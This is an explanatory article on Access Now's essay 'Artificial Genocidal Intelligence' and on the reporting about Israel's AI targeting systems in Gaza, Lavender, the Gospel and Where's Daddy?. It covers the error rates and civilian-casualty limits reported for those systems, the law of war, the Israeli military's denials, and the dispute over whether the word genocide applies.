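# Access Now's "Artificial Genocidal Intelligence" and the dispute over Israel's AI targeting in Gaza

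## What was reported about the targeting systems used in Gaza

In May 2024 the digital rights organisation Access Now published *Artificial Genocidal Intelligence*, an essay arguing that Israel's AI targeting systems in Gaza automate war crimes and that governments must ban such systems. The essay's description of how the systems work relies largely on reporting by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call.

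The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led militants attacked southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and abducted about 240. Israel started bombing Gaza the same day. By September 2026, Gaza's health authorities had reported more than 73,000 Palestinians killed, according to the Reuters report *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026). The +972 investigations deal mainly with the air strikes and how the military found so many people and buildings to hit.

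### The legal rules and the type of software

Under the law of war's rule of distinction, an attacker may target only fighters and military objectives, never civilians. An attack on a lawful target may be legal even if it kills civilians, but the rule of proportionality forbids it if the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. The duty of precautions requires the attacker to do what is feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm. Human Rights Watch (2024), in a technical and legal review of the Israeli tools, adds that the law presumes a person to be a civilian, and that a fighter who goes home remains a lawful target, though an attack on the house must satisfy the other rules.

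A decision-support system informs a person, who then decides whether to use force, while an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone activates it. The Israeli tools described below do not fire weapons, and Human Rights Watch treats them as data-processing systems that support decisions, because a human decides on each attack separately. Much of what the officers told +972 concerns how little sometimes went into that decision.

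### The Gospel

+972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published on 30 November 2023, drew on seven unnamed current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. It described the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), software that processes surveillance data and recommends buildings and other structures to bomb, including private homes. The Israeli military had already announced on 2 November that it was using Habsora to "produce targets at a fast pace".

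The best evidence on speed comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military. In 2023 he told the news site Ynet about the AI tools of a targeting division that the military had set up in 2019. He said the military had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that in the war of May 2021 "the machine" produced 100 a day.

The pace of bombing also rose. The military said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the new war, or about 430 a day. The rate was about 136 a day in 2021 and between 103 and 122 in 2014, and intelligence sources told +972 that the air force ran out of targets with any military value in both of those wars. The magazine suggests that the Gospel explains why this did not happen again. That may well be right, but it is an inference, and the military had also widened its definition of a target, which would lengthen the list with or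 without AI. The same sources said it was bombing things it had mostly left alone before, such as the homes of junior Hamas members.

The Israeli military calls high-rises and public buildings such as universities and banks "power targets". By its own figures, they made up 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days of the war. Three sources who had planned or carried out such strikes in earlier wars said the aim was to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. Human Rights Watch points out that the law of war has no concept of a "power target" and that each building must qualify as a military objective in its own right.

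A former officer among the November sources said that a person goes over the targets before each attack but "need not spend a lot of time on them". Someone who had worked in the targeting division said that staff went through a checklist and that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. Five sources confirmed that the file on a private home lists how many civilians an attack would probably kill. Commanders could then set a general limit on those deaths. Under "Collateral Damage 5", one source explained, officers could strike every target with five or fewer expected civilian deaths.

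### How Lavender rates people

In *‘Lavender’* (2024), Yuval Abraham, the journalist behind both investigations, described a system that marks people instead of buildings. His sources were six intelligence officers who had served in the current war and had first-hand experience of AI target generation. He identified them at most by an initial. Abraham shared their accounts with the Guardian before publication, and the newspaper used them in *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), so the two reports rest on the same evidence on most points. The military denies using AI to identify militants and calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

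The officers' account starts with a change of policy. In earlier wars, only senior operatives were "human targets", and there were a few dozen of them. Officers had to "incriminate" each one by cross-checking the evidence of his role, finding his address and establishing when he was at home. The Guardian had its own sources for this part, several people who had developed targets in previous wars, and they said that a legal adviser signed off each decision. After 7 October the military made every member of Hamas's armed wing a human target, whatever his rank. It then had to find tens of thousands of men it knew very little about. "We didn't know who the junior operatives were," a senior officer called B. told Abraham.

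Lavender was used to find suspected militants. Its developers fed it data on known operatives of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The software learned which characteristics ("features") those people shared and then looked for the same features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. The officers did not say which features Lavender uses. The usual examples come from *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book by the then commander of Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit. The book describes a very similar "target machine" but does not name Lavender. Its examples include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often, though many civilians also do the last two in a war.

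Human Rights Watch has made a reasonable guess about the method, based on a February 2023 presentation in which the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200 described a tool for finding new suspects. It concluded that the tool uses "positive unlabeled learning" and is either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The Guardian's *Intelligence Video raises doubt over IDF denial it finds targets using AI* (2024) quotes a similar description from the unit, in which officials start with a group of whom they know only some members and use data science to "find the rest of them".

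An ordinary classifier learns from examples of both kinds, say confirmed militants and confirmed civilians. Here the developers have confirmed militants and a huge remainder about whom nobody has decided anything. Most of the remainder are civilians and some are undiscovered militants, so treating them all as civilians would teach the software to overlook exactly the people it is supposed to find. A textbook remedy is to train the model on a different question, namely how likely a person with features $x$ is to be on the list of known members, and then to correct for the members whom the list misses:

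$$P(\text{member} \mid x) = \frac{P(\text{on the list} \mid x)}{c}$$

Here $c$ is the share of all members who are on the list. If a fifth of members are on the list, someone whose profile gives a 10 per cent chance of being listed has a 50 per cent chance of being a member. The formula only works if the list is a random sample of the membership, and it requires an estimate of $c$.

It is not publicly known whether Lavender uses this correction, but both conditions look doubtful in Gaza. If Israel did not routinely track junior operatives before the war, as B. said, the known members were presumably more senior than the people the military now wanted to find, and their phones and contacts may have looked different. Estimating $c$ requires a settled definition of membership, and one of Abraham's sources doubted that there was one. Such a definition would have to settle whether to count a man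 who takes no salary from Hamas but helps it "with all sorts of things", or someone who left years ago. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, people he did not regard as militants. Software that learns from their communications will tend to pick out other people who communicate like civilians.

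The system rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, and officers choose the threshold above which a person becomes a potential target. B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", while superiors shouted for more. When officers defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began to flag police officers and civil defence staff.

Four of the six officers said that Lavender marked up to 37,000 people. B. called that the peak and said the number changed constantly, depending on the definition used. The Guardian notes that American and Israeli estimates before the war gave Hamas's armed wing about 25,000 to 30,000 members. Islamic Jihad's fighters might account for part of the gap, and a low threshold for marking people could account for the rest. The 37,000 figure is the number of people on the list at one moment, not the number attacked or killed.

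### From a rating to an air strike

For about the first two weeks of the war, Lavender was an auxiliary tool. Then, the sources said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its selections by hand and judged 90 per cent of them correct. On that basis the army let officers adopt its lists wholesale, without looking at the raw intelligence or asking why a person had scored highly.

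The only remaining check on junior suspects was for an officer to confirm that the target was a man. The armed wings have no women in their ranks, so a female target meant a mistake. Listening to the target's voice was enough. B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day, and that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". More than one source described the check, but only B. gave the 20-second figure. He also said that permission to bomb still depended on an assessment of civilian harm, which people who quote the figure tend to leave out. The check could not detect the error when Lavender had wrongly marked a man. B. said this happened most often when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man.

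Next the military had to locate the target. Its surveillance systems linked each person to a family house, and tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", alerted an officer when the person went in. The sources said officers first entered several thousand people into such programs, among them anti-tank operatives, members of Hamas's special forces and anyone who had crossed into Israel on 7 October. Later they entered everyone Lavender had marked. One source recalled adding about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped, a decision that seemed serious to him only in retrospect. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm further technical details. It also considers phone location too imprecise to establish that a particular person is in a particular house.

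The officers said the military chose to bomb people at home because that was the easiest place to find them. They agreed that Hamas fights from among civilians and runs tunnels under hospitals and schools, but said there was no military activity in most of the houses they marked. Abraham also cites UN figures showing that 6,120 of the people killed in the first month of the war, more than half of the total, belonged to 1,340 families. These figures are consistent with a policy of bombing homes, but they cannot show which of those homes the military targeted because of Lavender.

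Three sources said that the military killed junior suspects only with unguided bombs, which bring down a whole house. Guided bombs were expensive and in short supply. A junior suspect who lived in a high-rise might be spared, because killing him would have taken a precision weapon that could destroy a single floor. CNN reported in December 2023 that American intelligence had estimated that about 45 per cent of the Israeli air force's munitions in Gaza were unguided. The estimate makes the sources' claim plausible, but it does not break the bombs down by type of target.

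The last step was a limit on civilian deaths. One source said officers could kill up to 20 civilians along with a junior operative, and another said up to 15, so Abraham's figure of "15 or 20" rests on two sources. B. said that officers at first attacked almost without considering civilian harm, that the limit later fell from 15 to five, and that it then rose again because a limit of five made it hard to bomb a house with the whole family inside. For senior commanders, the sources spoke of limits above 100. One said that the army authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, a brigade commander, in October 2023. As for the actual toll, a paramedic at the scene counted between 50 and 70 casualties on the first day.

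A fixed allowance for civilian deaths is hard to reconcile with proportionality, which requires weighing the advantage of a particular attack against its harm. Sarah Harrison, a former lawyer at the US Department of Defense, told the Guardian that 15 civilian deaths might be proportionate on some occasions and definitely not on others, so no single number can apply to a whole category of targets. A US general who had helped run the campaign against Islamic State said in 2021 that the allowance for a low-level commander had typically been zero.

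The limit also depends on an accurate count of civilians. B. said that officers could not really tell who was at home, and Abraham reports that automated software miscounted the people in each house. He also reports that sometimes the target had left before the bomb fell and nobody had checked again. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found possible evidence of how the military counted civilians in the source code of its evacuation website. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and gave population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. The data appeared to be meant for projecting civilian harm, among other things, but the organisation could not establish for certain how the military used it.

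### How long it went on

The officers disagreed about how long the mass bombing of junior operatives lasted. E. said that it took place only in the first week or two and that the military stopped it mainly to save munitions for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. Other sources agreed that by April 2024 the military was no longer mass-producing junior targets to bomb in their homes, but they attributed this to American pressure. Such bombing had also become impractical because most homes were damaged or destroyed and almost everyone was displaced.

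E.'s dates are hard to reconcile with the other accounts, though. The sources placed the wholesale approval of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, which is when E. said the bombing ended. Another officer said that tens of thousands of people went into the tracking systems a few weeks after that, as ground troops entered Gaza, and A. remembered the allowance of 20 civilians lasting for most of his service. Perhaps they worked in different units or were describing different phases of the war. The accounts support an intense early period of uncertain length, but not the idea that Lavender drove the whole war in this way.

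Not all six sources were critical of the system. One thought it reasonable to accept the machine's errors when targeting junior militants, because in war "there is no time to incriminate every target". B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

### The film "NAZA" and other reporting

In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor presented their documentary "NAZA" at the Venice Film Festival. The title is the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. In +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026), the directors write that they interviewed 24 soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers, and concealed their identities because the soldiers feared retaliation.

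According to Balmer, officers in the film describe an AI-assisted system that identified targets with data from thousands of hacked mobile phones, and say that the words "daddy's home", picked up on a child's phone, would be enough to trigger an air strike. If that is accurate, home tracking relied on what people said near a phone as well as on its location. Abraham told Reuters that the expected civilian deaths sometimes reached 500. Ben Kimon (2026) reports in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film* that the military denies having approved strikes at that level and denies that AI selected targets.

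The film's 24 witnesses confirm the earlier articles less than their number suggests, because some of them may well be among the original six. The directors say they had already published some of the testimony in their investigations, and The Film Verdict describes the film as based on those investigations. The directors told Screen Daily that they had verified their allegations "multiple times with multiple individuals". Abraham was more specific in an earlier podcast interview, +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, where he said that when he has only testimony he wants at least three sources, often four or five, and more for a big claim. The 37,000 figure and the claim about unguided bombs meet that standard. The limit of 15 or 20 civilians and the 20-second check do not, at least by the source counts he published in 2024, although he openly attributed them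 to the one or two people who gave them. Outsiders cannot repeat this checking while the witnesses stay anonymous, and the military makes the same complaint in Arutz 7's *צה"ל במתקפה על הסרט "נז"א* (2026).

Reporting by other large outlets supports some of these claims. In the same interview, Abraham says that The New York Times later confirmed the authorisation to kill up to 20 civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant. That would be the most valuable corroboration, because the figure came from so few people and so much of the legal argument depends on it. The Associated Press found that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology "skyrocketed" after 7 October 2023, according to Common Dreams. This supports the general picture of a military that relies heavily on AI and commercial computing, but it does not show how Lavender rates people or what officers did with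 the ratings. The evidence for the 37,000, the male-only check and the 20 seconds is the testimony of the officers who spoke to Abraham.

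## Access Now's argument that the systems automate abuse

Access Now monitors internet shutdowns around the world and coordinates #KeepItOn, an international campaign against them. It published its essay on Gaza on 9 May 2024, about five weeks after Abraham's article on Lavender. The essay presents an argument about what kind of technology the Israeli systems are and contains no new reporting on them.

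Access Now argues that the software doing the damage in Gaza is "mundane and not particularly sophisticated" surveillance technology, rather than the "killer robots" beyond human control that dominate public debate about AI in war. Police forces already use similar software to forecast crime, and Access Now sees Lavender and the Gospel as the same practice carried into war, where a mistake can kill someone. It argues that malfunctions lead the army to kill people it has misidentified, but that the systems also do grave harm when they work as intended, because they reduce people to data points and help the army kill on a large scale. In both cases, it says, officers can hide a human decision behind software that looks objective. Access Now concludes that there is no humane way to use Lavender or Where's Daddy? and that governments must ban them, together with predictive policing and mass biometric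 surveillance.

Access Now sorts the AI tools that Israel has used in Gaza into three categories:

- Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, among which it counts armed quadcopters, automated gun turrets along the Gaza border and a border robot called Jaguar.
- Facial recognition and other biometric surveillance, including a system that, according to The New York Times, uses technology from the Israeli company Corsight and from Google Photos to pick out faces in crowds.
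- Target-generation systems, meaning the Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy?.

"Artificial Genocidal Intelligence" classifies some of the systems loosely. Soldiers fly the quadcopters by remote control, so they are not autonomous weapons, and Where's Daddy? tracks people whom officers have already marked. This barely weakens the argument, which is mostly about Lavender.

### How many people Lavender wrongly marked

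Access Now cites Lavender's reported error rate of 10 per cent as evidence of malfunction. Ten per cent of the 37,000 people marked at the peak is 3,700, but that figure is rather hard to interpret.

The error rate comes from the sample that intelligence staff checked about two weeks into the war. Abraham gives its size only as "several hundred". If they checked 300 people and found 30 errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly

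$$0.10 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{300}} \approx 0.10 \pm 0.034$$

or 6.6 to 13.4 per cent. For 37,000 people, that means between about 2,400 and 5,000 errors. A larger sample would narrow the range, but sampling error is probably the smallest problem here.

The threshold matters more, because the sample measured the error rate only at the threshold officers were using at the time, and they later lowered it on days when they ran short of targets. A lower threshold adds people with lower scores, and a larger share of them will be civilians. In an invented example, 20,000 people pass a strict threshold and 10 per cent of them are errors. A looser threshold adds another 17,000, of whom 30 per cent are errors. The list now has 37,000 names and 7,100 errors, a rate of 19 per cent, although nobody has changed the software. In *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary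 for the British defence think tank RUSI, Noah Sylvia warns that a low threshold could lead to "an effectively indiscriminate campaign against a population".

A rough cross-check also suggests that 3,700 is too low. If 10 per cent of the 37,000 were errors, the other 33,300 were real members. But pre-war estimates gave Hamas's armed wing only 25,000 to 30,000 members. To reach 33,300, Lavender would have had to find nearly all of them, plus several thousand from the smaller Islamic Jihad, and software that looks for people who resemble known members will miss some. So either the armed groups were larger than estimated, the error rate at the peak was well above 10 per cent, or the staff who checked the sample defined "militant" broadly.

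Abraham describes the result of Lavender's accuracy check in two ways, so the staff may have counted some civilians as correct targets. In one passage, Lavender was 90 per cent accurate in identifying "affiliation with Hamas". In another, 10 per cent of the targets were not members of the military wing. Hamas governed Gaza, so a clerk or a police officer could be affiliated with it and still be a civilian, whom it is unlawful to attack. If the staff counted such people as correct, more than 10 per cent of the marked people were unlawful targets. The staff also had no certain record of who belonged to the armed groups, and could only compare Lavender's ratings with their own judgement.

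Access Now similarly objects that there is no robust way to test such a system. That objection is hard to reconcile with its use of the 10 per cent figure, unless one treats the figure as the army's own, probably favourable, estimate.

Nobody has published a figure for how many people the army killed because Lavender had wrongly marked them. The 3,700 is not a count of those deaths either, because officers still had to find a marked man at home and compare the expected civilian deaths with the limit before an attack. C., one of Abraham's sources, said that if an attack fell through, there were "another 36,000 waiting". The sample may also have missed errors that arose after the rating, such as when a marked man gave his phone to his brother.

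### The comparison with predictive policing

Access Now calls the targeting systems "merely the apex" of predictive policing. It gives no evidence that Lavender was developed from police software, so this is only an analogy, though a good one in some respects.

Police software often learns from arrests, which reflect where officers patrol as well as who breaks the law. In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a predictive-policing algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. It would have sent officers mainly to Black and low-income neighbourhoods, although survey data suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly across the city. Lavender has a similar weakness because it learned from labels assigned by Israeli intelligence, and features like frequent changes of phone are only indirect signs of membership.

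Both kinds of software also look for a rare trait in a large population, so they can wrongly flag many people even with a small error rate. Lavender could correctly pass over 99.8 per cent of Gaza's civilians and still mark about 3,700 of them.

The closest police equivalent is probably a gang database. London's Metropolitan Police used to keep one called the Gangs Matrix, which scored people by their supposed risk of violence. Amnesty International found in 2018 that officers treated weak signs, such as social media contacts and a taste for certain music videos, as evidence of gang links.

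The analogy is weaker on prediction. Access Now points to findings that machine learning cannot reliably predict "potential future criminality". A future crime may never happen, but whether someone belongs to Hamas's armed wing is a fact about the present, which enough evidence could in principle settle. Research on forecasting crime is therefore weak evidence of how well software can detect members, and the case against Lavender has to rest on its data and its loose definitions.

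The law is also different in war. A court may not convict someone because software expects him to offend, but an army may kill a member of an enemy armed group because he is a member, without warning or trial. In one way this strengthens Access Now's case, because no judge can later correct a mistake. But it also means that a peacetime rights argument cannot simply be applied to war. The rule of distinction requires an army to sort people by membership of an armed group somehow, so Access Now would need to show that software does this worse than the officers who would otherwise do it, or that software removes some other safeguard.

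There is some evidence that the Israeli military was not checking its strikes for mistakes. When police arrest the wrong person, they can at least learn of the error from an acquittal. RUSI's analyst found no indication that the military was trying to learn from its strikes, and he cites +972's report that it had stopped assessing the damage from attacks on junior militants. Without that information, the model's developers cannot correct its errors.

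### Harm when the system works as intended

The error rate matters less to Access Now's case than it first appears. A., another officer Abraham interviewed, gave the example of a house with one Hamas operative and ten civilians inside. Suppose the army bombs 100 such houses and has misidentified ten of the men. The 90 correct strikes kill 90 militants and 900 civilians, and the ten mistaken strikes kill 110 civilians, including the misidentified men. Perfect identification would have saved those 110, about 11 per cent of the 1,010 civilians killed. Real strikes varied widely, so this is not an estimate for Gaza. But if an army accepts many civilian deaths for each target, most of the civilians it kills will die in strikes on people it has identified correctly.

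Access Now also supports the premise with a quotation from the Israeli military: "right now we're focused on what causes maximum damage". Rear Admiral Daniel Hagari, the military's spokesman, said this at a briefing for Israeli military correspondents on 10 October 2023. A harsher version spread the same day. Common Dreams, crediting Haaretz, quoted him as saying "The emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". *The Algorithmically Accelerated Killing Machine*, an essay from 4S, a scholarly society for science and technology studies, later used that version to argue that the case for AI targeting had shifted from precision to faster destruction.

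In a press release of 25 December 2023, the IDF (the Israeli military) denied that Hagari had said this in Hebrew or in English. According to the release, he said that, in "balancing accuracy" and "the scope of damage", the military was "focusing on maximum damage". The military said that by accuracy he meant being selective about which Hamas targets to strike, and by damage he meant damage to Hamas's military apparatus, not to Gaza as a whole. It added that "exactness" would be a better translation of the Hebrew word, *diyuk*. To support these later explanations, the military appealed to the sentences before and after the remark but did not print them.

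Access Now's version of Hagari's remark is close to the one the military accepts, though it leaves out the half about accuracy. More importantly, the quoted words don't concern AI, and Hagari spoke more than a week before the reported approval of Lavender's lists, so the remark can't show what the software was for. Even as the military interprets it, though, the remark shows that commanders had stopped being selective and wanted to strike as many Hamas targets as possible.

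### Whether software or policy caused the deaths

Perhaps the software hardly matters if commanders wanted more strikes anyway, since people decided to bomb family homes and set the limits on civilian deaths. In *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, Kingsley (2024) reported for The New York Times that the military leadership issued a new order at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack, allowing officers to endanger up to 20 people in each air strike. That was about two weeks before officers could adopt Lavender's lists wholesale. The newspaper interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, so the finding does not rest on Abraham's six sources. RUSI's analyst thinks the military used AI to "expand and expedite" its targeting, but he blames the failures "solely on human choices".

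*Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, by Ben Daniel (+972 Magazine, 30 November 2026), gives the fullest answer to this objection. Daniel agrees that the intent came first and from people, and argues that AI supplied the means. He retells a story from the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth about a cabinet meeting some 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. Halevi replied that the army had not approved that many. Netanyahu said targets did not matter to him and told Halevi to bring down buildings. About a month later, the army's count had reached 15,000.

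The story supports Ben Daniel up to a point. It shows that the government wanted more destruction than the army's procedures could deliver, and AI is a plausible reason why the shortage of targets ended. But Netanyahu's answer also suggests another option, bombing without approved targets. Air forces flattened cities in the Second World War without software. Ben Daniel's better point is that AI let the army present mass bombardment as thousands of separate attacks, each with its own target and approval. Lawyers applying the law of war also assess attacks one at a time, so they could in theory approve every strike without considering the total.

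The dispute over causes is partly a false choice, because the rules of 7 October and the targeting software both contributed to the civilian toll of the air strikes. That toll is roughly the number of strikes multiplied by the average number of civilians killed in each. The rules raised the average, and the software helped raise the number of strikes because it could name tens of thousands of suspects, where officers had once built cases against a few dozen. Since the two factors multiply, it makes little sense to ask what share of the deaths each caused, and reducing either would have saved many lives.

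The Washington Post, in a passage reproduced on Slashdot, reported that some people familiar with the military's practices think automation enabled the higher casualty limits by making it easy to generate large numbers of low-level targets. The military told the newspaper that the tools had, if anything, "minimized collateral damage". The order of 7 October is evidence against Lavender having prompted the first loosening of the limits, but a long list of targets could still have kept them high afterwards.

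Ben Daniel goes too far when he calls the killing of suspected junior operatives with their families the "defining feature" of the genocide. Abraham's sources said that the mass bombing of junior operatives had ended by April 2024. The recorded death toll was then a little over 30,000, and it has since passed 73,000. Some of the deaths recorded since then happened earlier, but much of the killing probably came after the phase that Lavender made possible.

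Access Now's argument about responsibility is stronger than the phrase "blamed solely on human choices" might suggest. It claims only that the software makes it harder to see who is to blame, not that the software itself is. A former senior military official said, in a report carried by the NZ Herald, that intelligence reports to senior leaders did not show whether a finding came from a human analyst or an AI system, which made it hard to evaluate. An internal audit also found that some of the tools for processing Arabic failed to interpret key slang. B. told Abraham that the machine "did it coldly" and that this "made it easier". None of this removes anyone's legal responsibility, but it would make an investigator's work difficult.

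### The word "genocidal"

The Genocide Convention of 1948 defines genocide as certain acts, including killing, committed "with intent to destroy, in whole or in part," a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, as such. The purpose must be to destroy the group, so knowing that an attack will kill many civilians is not enough. The International Court of Justice infers that purpose from a pattern of conduct only if no other inference is reasonable.

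Access Now says little about intent. Its title includes the word "genocidal", a heading refers to "automating genocide", and one sentence mentions the "even genocidal" wartime impact of the technology. But the legal test is intent, not impact, and the closest it offers to evidence of intent is the truncated "maximum damage" quotation. Elsewhere the wording is more cautious, with a subtitle about "war crimes" and a reference to "alleged atrocity crimes". Radeljić (2026), in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, has since developed a similar phrase into an academic concept that describes targeting systems that "classify, legitimize, and execute violence". Ben Daniel does address intent, which he finds in statements by Israel's prime minister, president and cabinet ministers.

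The testimony about Lavender is hard to use as evidence of genocide, because a system that rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group suggests that the army was looking for fighters. Israel can cite that in its defence. But D., another intelligence officer, told Abraham that the permissive casualty policy had "an element of revenge", and that once the army approved almost any collateral damage, the official link between each target and Hamas lost its meaning. A motive of revenge does not by itself prove an intent to destroy a people. If the officers' accounts are true, they are much more direct evidence of disproportionate attacks, which are war crimes.

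Access Now did not make the case that Israel committed genocide, but other bodies have. In September 2025 a UN commission of inquiry chaired by Navi Pillay, a former UN human rights chief, concluded that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza. It found that Israel had carried out four of the five acts listed in the Genocide Convention. It inferred intent from officials' statements and from the conduct of the war as a whole, including the siege, hunger and the destruction of health care, so the finding does not depend on Lavender. The commission is an independent investigative body, not a court. Israel's foreign ministry called the report distorted and false and demanded that the UN abolish the commission.

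South Africa brought a genocide case against Israel at the International Court of Justice in December 2023. In January 2024 the court ordered Israel to take all measures in its power to prevent genocidal acts, and it issued further orders that March and May. It held that Palestinians in Gaza had a plausible right to protection from genocide. Joan Donoghue, then the court's president, later explained that the court had not found it plausible that genocide was taking place. The court has since extended Israel's deadline for its written defence into 2026, and lawyers following the case did not expect a final judgment before 2027. Israel rejects the charge. It says it is fighting Hamas in self-defence, that it tries to limit harm to civilians and that Hamas puts them in danger by operating among them.

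## The Israeli military's denial and the dispute over human control

The Israeli military says that people choose its targets and that Lavender and the Gospel only help them find and organise information. It made this case briefly in its April 2024 reply to the Guardian and at length in a June 2024 article. It updated the article on 19 October 2026, a little over a month after "NAZA" opened in Venice.

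### How the military says it chooses targets

In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF said Lavender was "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack".

According to the IDF's longer explanation, an intelligence analyst works from intercepted communications, aerial images, informants, captured documents and other sources. The Gospel may suggest a building for the analyst to look into, and Lavender may connect scattered records about a person. The analyst must then examine independently whether the building or person meets the legal definition of a target. A person meets it by belonging to an organised armed group or taking a direct part in hostilities. The IDF says a standing procedure, binding on every intelligence officer, forbids using either tool as the only basis for identifying a target.

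An authorised intelligence officer must approve the analyst's conclusion. An operational commander outside the intelligence staff then decides whether to strike. Before each attack, the military must take feasible precautions and assess whether that particular strike is proportionate. Its procedures forbid approving strikes by category.

If officers follow these rules, a false rating can lead to a death only if the analyst, the approving officer and the commander all miss the mistake. The military also argues that the tools prevent errors. Hamas has tens of thousands of fighters and hides among civilians, so the relevant records are scattered through more data than analysts could search by hand.

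Ben Kimon reports that the military, in its reply to "NAZA", also said its binding directives had never given automatic permission for strikes that endanger a fixed number of civilians, such as 20 for a junior operative. The military added that it assesses the results of its strikes, and that these assessments had led to reviews of hundreds of incidents.

The military's main objection to the film is that its witnesses saw only part of the targeting process. A military official told i24NEWS that targeting has seven stages and that all the interviewees served in the first. Such a person might remember an early estimate of the civilians near a target without learning what precautions the planners took later. According to i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026), the military also complained that the film cites no directives or records and gives no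 dates or places for the strikes it describes. The filmmakers had declined to give the military a copy, so it relied partly on a representative's account of a public screening.

The official's objection about stages is a good one where the witnesses discuss proportionality, which commanders assess later. It is much weaker against the 20-second check that B. described to Abraham, because intelligence staff work at the stage where targets are identified. The objection is also hard to reconcile with the IDF's statement of 11 September 2026 that nobody could verify whether the witnesses had served in the military, since two weeks later the official said they had all worked in one stage.

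### What the military denies and what it leaves open

| Claim in the reporting | The military's position |
|---|---|
| The Gospel suggests buildings to attack. | It accepts that the tool suggests objects to research, and says an analyst must examine each one. |
| Lavender rates people by their likely membership of an armed group. | It calls Lavender a database and denies using AI to predict who is a militant. |
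| An officer approved each junior target in about 20 seconds. | It says an independent examination is compulsory, and gives no figure for how long one takes. |
| Officers could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians with a junior suspect. | It denies that its directives ever gave automatic permission for a fixed number. |
| The military bombed junior suspects at home with unguided bombs. | It rejects the claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people at home, and says most of its munitions are guided. |

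Several of these denials concern written rules. The directives could have required an independent examination even if officers under pressure did not carry one out.

The dispute over casualty limits may be narrower than it looks. In its response to The New York Times, the IDF said the newspaper had wrongly implied a "sweeping authority" to endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. But The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* refers to occasions when the military sets a "formula" for how many civilian deaths per Hamas official are acceptable, and adds that the formula is never meant to produce automatic approval. The military apparently did use numbers of some kind, but it is still disputed whether a strike within those numbers received its own proportionality assessment.

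An "independent" review may also rely on the same intelligence as the suggestion it checks. In the June 2024 article, the military says that an analyst examines a suggestion from the Gospel in light of the sources behind it, and consults additional sources "to the extent" that they are relevant. An analyst who goes back to the same intercepted call may notice a bad translation, but will probably not notice that someone else was carrying the phone.

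The military's denial about prediction is the hardest to accept. In April 2024 it said that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives", or one that tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. The tool described in the Unit 8200 lecture of February 2023 sounds very much like such a system. According to Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024), the lecturer described machine learning "for finding new terrorists" and said the tool was first used in Gaza in 2021.

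The denial could be consistent with the lecture if by "identifies" the military means the final decision that someone is a lawful target, which it reserves for people. That reading doesn't explain the claim about prediction, though, because ranking people by their likeness to known militants is a prediction about who is a militant. Or perhaps the tool in the lecture was not Lavender and the military had stopped using that tool by April 2024, but then it could easily have said so. The current version of the military's longer article makes a more modest claim, that the tools do not select targets "autonomously", and leaves out the sentence about prediction. The lecture is strong evidence that the unit had software for rating people, but not of how carefully officers checked the ratings.

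### Elliott's reconciliation and Cox's objections

Christopher Elliott, a war crimes researcher based in Canada, thinks the two accounts are largely compatible. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, published on the international law blog Opinio Juris in April 2024, he argued that the military describes what the tools are for and how targeting should work, while Abraham's sources describe what officers did with the tools after 7 October. Both sides agree that the software collects data on people and that a human approves each target. Elliott accepts that a list of 37,000 names could be a useful starting point if enough analysts investigated each one, but he says killing someone based on the list alone would be "reckless and undeniably criminal".

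This is probably the best available reading of the evidence, but it favors the officers. It accepts the military's account of the rules and the officers' account of everything that happened in practice, which is the part that matters legally.

A former US military lawyer named Cox, who says he took part in thousands of legal reviews of targets, posted a long objection under the article. His most general complaint was that outsiders cannot judge the credibility of anonymous sources, and that Elliott was using hearsay to accuse an army of a campaign of war crimes. Elliott, a former journalist, replied that he trusted the outlets' methods and that many of the reported facts matched the military's own statements. The reports and the statements agree on what the tools are for, but not on how little checking took place, which Elliott's accusation depends on. Cox is right that no court should convict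 anyone on this evidence, but it can still be enough to justify an investigation.

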